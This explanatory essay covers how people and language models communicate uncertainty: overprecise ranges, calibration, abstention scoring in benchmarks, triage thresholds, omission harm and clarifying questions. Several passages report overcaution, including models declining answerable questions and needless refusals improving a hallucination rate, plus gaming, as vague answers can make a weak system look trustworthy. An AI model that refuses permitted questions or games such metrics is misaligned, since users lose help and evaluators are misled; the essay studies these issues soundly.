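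About 90% of the choices fit a simple rule in which people give the precise answer if their confidence in it passes a threshold, and otherwise give the coarse one. A model in which people weigh the expected payoff of both answers fit only 76%. People did move the threshold when the payoffs changed, giving more precise answers when the experimenters paid more for precision.

The rule fails when someone knows very little. A person with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out would have to say something like "between 1880 and 1970" to be reasonably sure of being right, and few people would say that. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) therefore added a second threshold, a minimum level of informativeness. People can meet both thresholds only if they know enough; otherwise, their answer has to fall short of one.

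Ackerman and Goldsmith let participants make their answers as coarse as they liked, but participants still often gave answers too precise for their own confidence, especially when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between an informative answer and one they were confident in. A respondent who feels obliged to say something informative is therefore most likely to be too precise on the questions they know least about.

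### Does a good guess excuse a narrow range?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that overprecise ranges need not be a sign of overconfidence. On their account, people who answer under uncertainty are usually guessing, and a good guess balances the chance of being true against informativeness. They measure informativeness by the share of possible answers that a guess rules out. A false guess is worth nothing, and the expected value of a guess is

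P(true) × J^(share of answers ruled out)

where J is larger the more the speaker cares about being informative.

In their example, three candidates are running for mayor. Joe has a 45% chance of winning, Don 35% and Ron 20%. If J is 8, "Joe" is worth 1.8, "Joe or Don" 1.6 and "one of the three" 1. The best guess is then "Joe", although he will probably lose. If J is 3, the best guess is "Joe or Don".

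The same balance between being right and ruling out alternatives makes a narrow range a better guess than a wide one, even for someone whose underlying probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Dorst and Mandelkern cite two findings in support. People who had given ten 90% ranges estimated that only about six of them were right, so they apparently didn't believe the "90%". And when experimenters asked for the two ends of an 80% range separately, the ranges contained the truth 57% of the time, compared with 39% when people gave the whole range at once. People who name one end at a time have no reason to make the range narrow, because a high number rules out as many alternatives as a low one.

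This is a plausible explanation of why people give narrow ranges, but someone who relies on those ranges can still make a bad decision. Suppose an assistant tells the gardener that it is 90% sure the last frost will come between 10 and 30 April, and she plans to plant on 1 May. If the last frost is as likely to fall after that range as before it, she infers a 5% chance of frost after she plants. With $100 worth of seedlings at risk, that is an expected loss of $5, so she doesn't spend $20 on a cold frame to protect them. But if the assistant's "90%" ranges contain the truth only half the time, the chance of a later frost is 25% and the expected loss is $25, so she should have bought the frame.

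The range might have been a fair guess if the assistant had offered it as one. The harm comes from the "90%", which she uses to calculate a risk. Critics of Dorst and Mandelkern similarly object that the experimenters asked for 90% ranges, so people who understood the request should have given them. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that the experiments rarely reward people properly for giving such ranges, and that a habit that works well in conversation may be hard to stop.

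A narrow range may also be the wrong kind of information for the decision. If the gardener is choosing between planting on 25 April and 5 May, she needs the probability of frost after each date more than a narrow range.

### Separating the estimate from its resilience

People often make a number vaguer to show that they aren't sure of it. Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that this throws information away. If the best estimate of a famine risk is 12%, rounding it to 10% changes it by a sixth, and the error carries over into every later calculation. Lewis proposes giving the precise estimate and saying how resilient it is, meaning how far it would likely move with more evidence or thought. For example, a forecaster could say "12%, but after another five hours of work I'd expect to move by 6 points".

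Rounding often does little harm. Lewis cites research in which rounding probabilities to the nearest 10% did not significantly worsen ordinary forecasters' scores, though it did worsen those of the best forecasters. He suspects the ordinary forecasters' scores also got slightly worse, but by too little for the studies to detect. He also accepts that precision can be overkill, as when someone going into town says they will be back in 13 minutes.

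Resilience matters more when two estimates are the same. Lewis contrasts the chance that a coin lands heads with the chance that it is before noon in a town he has never heard of. Both are 50%, but a few seconds of searching would move the estimate for the town to nearly 0 or 100%, while no search would move the estimate for the coin.

The gardeners from the previous section show when this difference should affect a decision. Each has $100 worth of plants outside, and covering them costs A $20 and B $60. Suppose an assistant gives a 50% chance of frost tonight. If either gardener has to decide at once, resilience makes no difference to her average payoff. A should cover her plants, and B should leave hers uncovered.

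Suppose they have time to check the local forecast. If the 50% already takes that forecast into account, checking is worth nothing. If the forecast is equally likely to move the estimate to 5% or 95%, checking lets both of them act at 95% and do nothing at 5%. A's average cost falls from $20 to $12.50, and B's falls from $50 to $32.50, so checking is worth $7.50 to A and $17.50 to B, before subtracting the effort it takes. If the forecast could move the estimate only to 45% or 55%, checking would be worth nothing to either of them, because A would still act above a threshold of 20% and B would still not act below a threshold of 60%.

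A reader who knows how resilient an estimate is can also judge how much weight to give her own knowledge. Suppose the 50% comes from 100 similar nights, 50 of them with frost, and B remembers two more such nights, both frosty. Adding them raises the estimate to only 51%. If the 50% came from two nights, one of them with frost, adding hers would raise it to 75%, and she should buy the covers.

Giving a confidence interval with an estimate does not seem to make people ignore it. In 12 studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), 17,615 participants predicted things such as sports results and then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without an interval. In all but one study, participants were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it included an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. It made no difference whether the interval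 was 75% or 95%. This suggests that giving a best guess with a range can avoid much of the dislike people show for a wide range alone.

### Ranges from language models

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small, now dated models for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time. People's ranges are similarly insensitive to the level of confidence requested. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models reason as if they saw only part of the distribution of possible answers and neglected its extremes.

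Larger models have done better on some tasks but still fall short:

| Test | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, rough estimates | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, forecasts from news | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |

The low figures in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) are partly due to hard questions. The models had to estimate statistics that the researchers had computed from raw data and that no published source gives. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently improve the results. Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models that could search news articles. All eleven gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the width of a range gave readers some information about the estimate's accuracy.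 In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse data, every model tested was worst at calibrating its ranges.

When a model's ranges are too narrow, developers can correct much of the error without retraining it. They compare its ranges with known answers on a set of questions, work out how much wider the ranges should have been, and widen later ones to match. Hobor and colleagues brought coverage close to the target this way, as did Epstein and colleagues. The latter also found that widening improved the models' average score by 54%, even though the score penalises width. Yaniv and Foster's students, however, complained that ranges widened in this way would be worthless. The correction depends on new questions resembling the old ones, which isn't guaranteed for a general-purpose assistant.

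### Answers at several levels of precision

Models can also adjust precision in words, by giving a year instead of a day or a country instead of a city. Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four models to do this in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. For questions about the lives of famous people, they sampled 20 answers from each model and looked for the most precise value on which at least 16 agreed. If the answers gave different birthdays for Einstein but nearly all put his birth in 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879". If no value had that much agreement, they trained it to say "I don't know".

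Ellinger and Groh score a wrong answer −1, no answer 0, and a correct answer by how far it narrows the possibilities:

G = log(prior uncertainty / remaining uncertainty) / log(prior uncertainty / finest uncertainty)

For dates, the prior uncertainty is 1,000 years and the most precise answer is a single day. A correct day therefore scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. A model that is certain of the year should add the day only if it is more than 77% sure of the day. These scores measure information and don't reflect what a reader needs the date for, a limit that Ellinger and Groh acknowledge.

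Training raised the average score on dates for all four models. Ministral, which has 3 billion parameters, improved from −0.24 to 0.30. Cutting all of its original dates down to the year would have scored only 0.15, so it had learned something about when to be precise. The largest model, Gemma, improved from −0.03 to 0.16, but cutting all of its dates down to the year would have scored 0.30. On other kinds of question, Gemma often replaced a refusal with a wrong answer after training. One likely reason is that a model's samples can agree because it keeps repeating the same mistake.

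*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to long answers. Its method splits an answer into single claims and prompts the model to rate its confidence in each. It then replaces each doubtful claim with the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold, much as Goldsmith and colleagues' participants did. In tests on five models, this left fewer errors than deleting the doubtful claims when both kept the same amount of information.

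Fewer errors didn't always make the answers more useful. Goren and colleagues had AI judges compare 100 pairs of original and vaguer answers for overall usefulness. The judges rated the vaguer answer more useful in 58 pairs and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, they rated the original more useful in 12 of 20 pairs and the vaguer answer in only 3. In many of those 12 pairs, both versions were about equally correct, but the vaguer one had less detail.

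Vague answers can also hide a model's weakness. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes a similar method, warns that developers could use it to make a poor system look trustworthy. It recommends reporting both how much detail the answers keep and how often the evidence supports them, so that a system can't score well just by giving vague answers.

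## When to answer and when to abstain

An assistant that doubts a precise answer can give a vaguer one or say "I don't know". Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, discourage abstaining because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday gains 1/365 of a point on average by naming a random day.

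Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods after training meant to prevent them. A model that always guesses scores higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

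They also checked how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, and the exam-style GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades open-ended replies from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable reply that contains invented facts.

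### Announcing a confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print a confidence target, t, with each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper lists the 75% penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a target of zero, wrong answers carry no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

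Some school exams and some earlier hallucination tests already subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the question so that a model can adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on its size, with higher penalties favoring models that abstain more often. They also want stated penalties added to the benchmarks on which developers already compete, because a separate hallucination test would count for little against the many others that reward guessing.

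Stating a target doesn't guarantee a model will follow it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, trivia questions with targets of 65% and 85%. They scored it by the same rule on a different scale. The model still answered 79% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong. Its average score was −0.14, so it would have done better by answering nothing.

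A separate component that judged each answer before releasing it did better. After training on 8,000 of the model's own answers, marked right or wrong, it released answers to 31% of the questions. Only 14.5% of those were wrong, and the average score rose to 0.04. On a second set of questions, not used in its training, its score was slightly below zero, partly because the marking accepted only exact matches to listed answers. After a partial review of the marks, the score was too close to zero to tell whether answering had helped.

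### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose the gardener asks the assistant when her variety of tomato first went on sale and how far to dilute a concentrated spray. A wrong year does her no harm, but a wrong dilution could kill the plants. Under a single confidence target, the assistant would need to be equally confident to answer either question.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own error cost. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half have a known answer, and half lack the information needed for one or rest on a false premise. A reply can score in four ways:

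- A right answer earns 1 point.
- A wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on the question. Any definite answer to a question that has none counts as wrong.
- Declining a question that has no answer earns 1 point.
- Declining a question that does have an answer loses C points, for the trouble of getting help elsewhere. C is the same for every question, and Lei and colleagues set it at 2.

For a question that has an answer, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average and declining is worth −C. The model should therefore answer when

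p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If L is 2 for the year and 10 for the dilution, and C is 2 for both, the thresholds are zero for the year and 8/11, or about 73%, for the dilution. A model that is only 10% sure of the year should still guess, because guessing loses 1.7 points on average and declining loses 2. A model that is 60% sure of the dilution should decline, because answering loses 3.4 points on average. If declining lost no points, the thresholds would rise to 67% and 91%. The confidence target of Kalai and colleagues is the same rule with C at zero and L equal to t/(1 − t).

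The rule assumes that the question is certain to have an answer, and even small doubts about that greatly raise the confidence the model needs to answer. If the model puts the chance that the question can't be answered from the information given at 20%, the same four scores yield higher thresholds. The confidence it needs, assuming an answer exists, rises from zero to 25% for the year and from 73% to 98% for the dilution.

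Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off as far as possible. They told each model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident, and otherwise to reply "I cannot answer". Their overall score runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The table shows six of the models. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the rates they report.

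| Model | Overall score | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.823 | 62% | 16% | 23% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.813 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.779 | 70% | 18% | 12% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 0.735 | 61% | 25% | 14% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.730 | 75% | 22% | 3% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.635 | 60% | 31% | 9% | 59% |

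GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers of all 20 models, well ahead of the older GPT-5, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 because it answered many more of the questions that have no answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest although it declined nearly a quarter of the questions it should have answered. For example, it did not answer a question about when evidence counts as hearsay, which has a standard legal definition. It also did not answer what kind of drink a Stinger and a Lynchburg Lemonade both are, even though the text it was given described each as a cocktail.

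Letting models reason at length before replying didn't reliably help. In the four models that Lei and colleagues compared, reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points but lowered the abstention rate on unanswerable ones by 9 to 24 points. The overall score rose by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by nearly 0.06 for MiMo V2.5 and hardly changed for the other two. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an earlier study in which training models to reason also made them worse at abstaining, by an average of 24% across only two pairs of models.

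### Weak points of the utility score

UtilityBench uses language models to estimate how harmful a wrong answer to each question would be. The models were given four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would harm an ordinary adult most and least. Lei and colleagues combined these choices into a ranking and checked it against the judgements of 25 students on 1,500 questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, so the models and the students broadly agreed on which errors were worse, with many exceptions.

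The ranking doesn't determine how large the penalty for an error should be relative to the reward for a right answer. Lei and colleagues chose that scale, setting the middle penalty at 2 because people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. Since C is also 2, the rule favours even a wild guess on every answerable question in the half of the benchmark with lower penalties. They also give each question the same penalty for everyone who asks it, although people have different thresholds for acting. Kalai and colleagues had considered penalties based on real harm and called them impractical for this reason.

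The ranking of models stayed about the same when Lei and colleagues varied C, the penalty for a needless refusal, between 0.5 and 4. It changed a great deal at 16 and above, where bold models such as GPT-5.6 Sol gained. The even split between answerable and unanswerable questions probably matters more than the size of this penalty. It favours cautious models, and there is no evidence that half the questions people ask an assistant are unanswerable.

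For someone making a decision, the most serious weakness is that the score has no category for a partial or hedged answer. One question describes a 51-year-old woman whose hands both tremble and asks which of four drugs is the best treatment. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, "Propranolol", counts as an error and loses 14.6 points because the question gives no diagnosis. Gemini 3.6 Flash's reply, "I cannot answer", earns a point. A more useful reply would say that propranolol is a common choice for one frequent cause of tremor, and that a doctor has to confirm the cause and check that the drug is safe for her. The benchmark has to count such a reply as either an answer or a refusal. Even a useful request for a missing detail counts as a refusal and earns no more than "I cannot answer".

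Kalai and colleagues make a similar simplification by sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", which they acknowledge is a "false trichotomy". They argue that it is still better than the false dichotomy of right and wrong. That seems fair for questions with one short answer, but it is less convincing for the gardener's question about frost, where the useful reply is a probability.

### The error costs that models assume

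An assistant that gives advice without knowing the user's priorities still has to use some threshold. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) worked out the thresholds several models use in emergency triage, the decision whether a patient needs emergency care now. They started from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. In that study, the service recommended emergency care in only 48% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital.

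Yamin and colleagues gave models the same written cases and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and whether the patient should go, yes or no. Comparing the two sets of replies shows the probability above which a model answers yes, and that threshold shows how it implicitly weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should answer yes whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%.

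The models were good at telling which cases were more urgent. For a randomly chosen emergency and non-emergency, the models in the main comparison gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. But their default thresholds differed widely between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that switched models or reasoning settings could therefore change its policy on missed emergencies without anyone deciding to.

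When Yamin and colleagues told models in plain language how bad each kind of error was, most adjusted their decisions in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when told that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, without sending more patients to hospital unnecessarily. Claude models adjusted less than the instructions called for. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning therefore helped models follow a stated trade-off in this study, whereas in UtilityBench it mostly made them answer more often.

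These results suggest that much of the product's failure came from too high a threshold rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The threshold doesn't explain all of it, because at the same rate of unnecessary visits, ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the version tested in the earlier study or see its instructions. The main comparison also rests on 64 emergency cases, which appear to be 16 variations on each of only four patients. A larger set that included less clear-cut emergencies gave similar results, though the ranking was somewhat weaker (88% to 94%).

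A model can rank cases well and still give probabilities that a patient couldn't use. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so applying a 9% threshold to them might not produce the intended trade-off. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose the threshold from a sample of its own reviewed cases. For a person at home, who has no such sample, they recommend that the system ask about priorities or apply a cautious default and say so.

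### Harm from what an answer leaves out

A refusal can't contain a false statement, so a test that counts only false statements makes it look harmless. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) also counts harm from what an answer leaves out. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across those cases. Recommending a harmful action counted as an error of commission, and leaving out one the patient needed, such as a critical test, counted as an error of omission.

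Wu and colleagues found that following a model's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. If the doctor had done nothing, there was potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so an assistant that refused every question would have been more dangerous than the worst model in the study, even though it would have made no errors of commission.

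The 80% figure may be too high. The automatic grader was strict and often marked a step as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The figures also describe what could happen if a doctor treated the reply as complete, not what happened to any patient.

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical advice, supports the same conclusion. All six models had higher average scores for harm from omission (0.79 to 2.28) than for harm from wrong advice (at most 0.61). GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission but only 0.09 for wrong advice. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's Opus did the scoring and also received the lowest score for omission harm.

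Longer answers aren't a complete remedy. In the NOHARM tests, an instruction to be thorough improved general-purpose models but made specialised clinical tools worse. In a trial with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI help improved the physicians' plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested.

### Targeted and indiscriminate abstention

If a model starts to abstain more often and a smaller share of its answers is wrong, it may have learned to spot its own errors, or it may be withholding many correct answers along with the wrong ones. An evaluator can tell which only by checking the answers it withheld.

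Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, recover the withheld answers with a two-stage test. The model first answers or abstains, and whenever it abstains, they make it give its best guess. With an answer to every question, they can measure the share of wrong answers that the model held back (errors caught) and the share of right answers that it gave straight away (right answers kept). The summary score is the sum of these two shares minus 1. A model that abstains at random on half the questions catches half its errors and keeps half its right answers, so it scores 0, while a model that abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong scores 1.

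Zong and colleagues used the test to compare ways of prompting a model to abstain. Their own prompt, I-CALM, has the model state its confidence, gives the scoring (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), and adds a few principles about honesty and evidence. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. The "confidence cut-off" ranks the answers by the model's stated confidence and releases the highest-ranked ones, up to the number released with I-CALM.

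| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors caught | Right answers kept | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Confidence cut-off | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |

Simply allowing the model to say "I don't know" produced the lowest error rate, but the model then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same permission, a small Llama model abstained on 99.8% of questions. The I-CALM prompt gave the best summary score on the Llama model and on a Gemini model, while the plain cut-off scored slightly better on GPT-5 mini.

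The summary score alone isn't enough to choose between the two versions. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 mini gives about 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones with simple permission, and about 36 right and 20 wrong with the I-CALM prompt. Assuming abstentions do no harm, people are better off with simple permission if a wrong answer harms them more than a right one helps them, even though its abstentions are less well targeted. The test also assumes that the model's forced guess matches the answer it would have given if it hadn't abstained.

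The announced points influenced when a model answered, but the model did not follow them strictly. With those points, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% sure, so fewer than 30% of its answers should be wrong if its confidence is calibrated. GPT-5 mini got 36% of its answers wrong. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for an error from 1 to 100, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. About 42% of its answers were wrong both before and after the change. Models that adjust to stated penalties in a triage decision may therefore ignore them when answering trivia, so an evaluator has to check each use separately.

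The same distinction matters for interpreting AA-Omniscience, a widely cited test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis. Its main index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Ravikumar notes that only three of 36 models scored above zero in the 2025 results, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

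Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it didn't get right, including those where it abstained. A model that never abstains has a rate of 100% even if it gets only one question wrong, and a model that abstains on every question has a rate of 0%.

A model with a low rate isn't necessarily useful, because the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows. Suppose one model gets 20 questions in 100 right, gets 4 wrong and declines 76. Its rate is 5%, because it answered 4 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. Another gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. The second gives three times as many right answers. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, the second is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a right one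 does good.

Needless refusals can even improve the hallucination rate. If the second model also declined 30 of the questions it had been getting right, it would still make 20 errors, but out of 70 instead of 40. Its hallucination rate would fall from 50% to 29%, and its users would lose half of its right answers.

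## Asking for facts that only the user has

An assistant that lacks a detail can also ask the user for it. The user's reply can lead to a better answer, but questions take up people's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything it doesn't know.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the gardener asks whether to cover her seedlings tonight. She has $100 worth of plants and covers cost $20, so she should cover them if the chance of frost is above 20%. The assistant has the forecast for her town but has no information on whether her garden lies in a hollow. The chance of frost is 45% in a hollow and 5% elsewhere, and a quarter of the town's gardens lie in hollows, so the assistant's best estimate for her garden is 15%.

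If the assistant answers at once, its best advice is to leave the plants uncovered, which loses her $15 on average. If it asks about the hollow first, there is a one in four chance she says yes and spends $20 on covers. Otherwise she says no and leaves the plants uncovered, at an average loss of $5. Asking lowers her average cost to $8.75, so the question is worth $6.25. The assistant should ask unless she would rather lose $6.25 than reply.

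Now suppose the assistant could ask only whether a wall shelters the bed. The chance of frost is 12% with a wall and 18% without one. Her reply would improve the estimate, but both numbers are below 20%, so the advice would stay the same and the question would waste her time.

A question is worth asking if its value of information, with the user's reply as the signal, exceeds the cost of asking. That value falls as the stakes fall. If the gardener had $5 worth of lettuce and a $1 cover, the question about the hollow would be worth only 31 cents.

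A question is useless if the user can't answer it or the assistant can't use the reply. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) sets conditions for asking, including that the user can answer, that the assistant can use the reply, and that a direct answer would have been wrong. It also reports that models sometimes invent an ambiguity to explain why their own guesses differ. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells the model to ask only if two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give.

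### Letting a model estimate the value

Dong and colleagues turned the rule into a procedure that needs no extra training. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or each possible diagnosis. It then writes several questions, predicts the replies to each, and estimates how much those replies would improve its final choice. It asks the question that would help most, and repeats the process until no question would help enough to justify asking it.

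They tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer
- buying a product in a simulated web shop when the request leaves out details such as size

The table shows GPT-4.1's results on the first two tasks. The score is the total from ten animal games worth 1 point each and one diagnosis worth 10 points, minus a penalty for the questions asked.

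| Rule for asking | Score at 0.01 points per question | Score at 0.05 points per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask 10 questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Ask 20 questions (10 for a diagnosis) | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ask while a question is worth its cost | 14.14 | 9.07 |

The procedure beat the best of the three confidence thresholds tested, 90%, whether the penalty per question was low or high. Asking 20 questions did slightly better than the procedure when the penalty was low and much worse when it was high. Across all the tasks, the procedure matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

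A fixed confidence threshold does not account for the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the model was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and a 90% threshold would have stopped it there with the wrong diagnosis. The procedure continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13. In an animal game, the procedure stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed alpaca, although the model was only 55% confident. Waiting for the threshold would have taken 17 questions and led to the same guess.

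The procedure did badly when the penalty for each question was high. In a separate series with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question. It lost by 0.90 points at a penalty of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where never asking was best. One likely reason is that the model overestimated how much the replies would help. The procedure also applies the same penalty to every question, though a tenth question probably annoys people more than a first.

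Sometimes it is better to guess and let the user correct any mistake. If the gardener wants a planting calendar, the assistant can assume a region and she can correct it in one line. But if a wrong guess leads her to plant seedlings too early and they freeze, correcting it won't save them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes the value of such corrections in its calculation of whether to ask. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, its method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the methods it was compared with.

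They also tried choosing questions by how much the replies would reduce the model's uncertainty, which would favour questions like the one about the wall. With GPT-5.4-mini, these uncertainty-based methods gave answers that were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Telling the model to reason for longer was no substitute for the calculation, because above the lowest effort settings the model asked very few questions.

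### Finding the fact that matters

Models are better at noticing that something is missing than at working out what it is. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests this with puzzles that models can't solve until they find out some missing facts. In the logic puzzles, models treated the information they had as sufficient in only 0.6% of cases. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of these puzzles, or the right three in more than 20% of the puzzles that needed three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

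Models that asked about a wrong fact first and a right one second ended up with enough information almost as often as those that asked about a right one first. The more common problem was that models stopped asking questions too early. An evaluator who checks only the final answer may miss this, because a model can guess correctly. On an earlier medical benchmark, one model got 60–70% of cases right before asking anything.

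These puzzles measure whether a fact is needed, but not how much harm omitting it does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured that harm with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans or rostering nurses. The AI agent gets a request and incomplete records. Before it submits a plan, it can question an "operator", played by a person or another model, who knows what has changed that day.

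Because these are mathematical planning problems, a solver can calculate the value of each hidden fact exactly in nearly every task. Every plan has a loss between 0 (the best possible plan) and 1 (a plan that can't be carried out or is at least that bad). The value of a fact is its regret:

Δ = min over plans x of max(loss of x if the fact holds, loss of x if it doesn't)

This is the worst loss the agent risks with the safest plan it can make without knowing the fact. Unlike the gardener's calculation, it needs no probabilities, because it uses the worse case instead of an average over both.

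One task concerns a sweet factory whose records have out-of-date prices. The best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 at the old price of glucose syrup and $5,110 at the old price of maltose. Both changes lower the best possible profit, but the syrup price doesn't change the best recipe, so its regret is zero and the agent loses nothing by not asking for it. Because the maltose price does change the recipe, an agent that knew everything else would still risk falling about 9% short of the best profit.

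The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task with two vans, the regret for the fact that the first van must be back by 10:00 is 0.353 when the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 when it also knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret is 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second, so the limit matters only in combination with other facts.

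Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with "twins" that sound just as important but don't change the best plan, such as a new deadline for the second van. They then tested four recent models, with a simulated operator:

| Model | Questions per task | Important facts learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
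| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that regularly asked questions learned somewhat more of the important facts than of the twins, but the margins of error overlap. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions each time but learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins.

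The benchmark is probably harsher than real life in one respect. The operator answers only questions about a specific thing, such as a particular van, so an agent that asks "has anything changed today?" learns nothing. A real dispatcher would often mention the deadline.

In another respect, simulated users make the test too easy, because they leave out needed facts less often than people do. Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. A model that relies on users to correct its mistakes may therefore do worse with people than in simulation, which is a reason to ask before acting. For their main tests, Tang and colleagues adjusted the simulated operator to behave more like the people.

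### When the costs are missing

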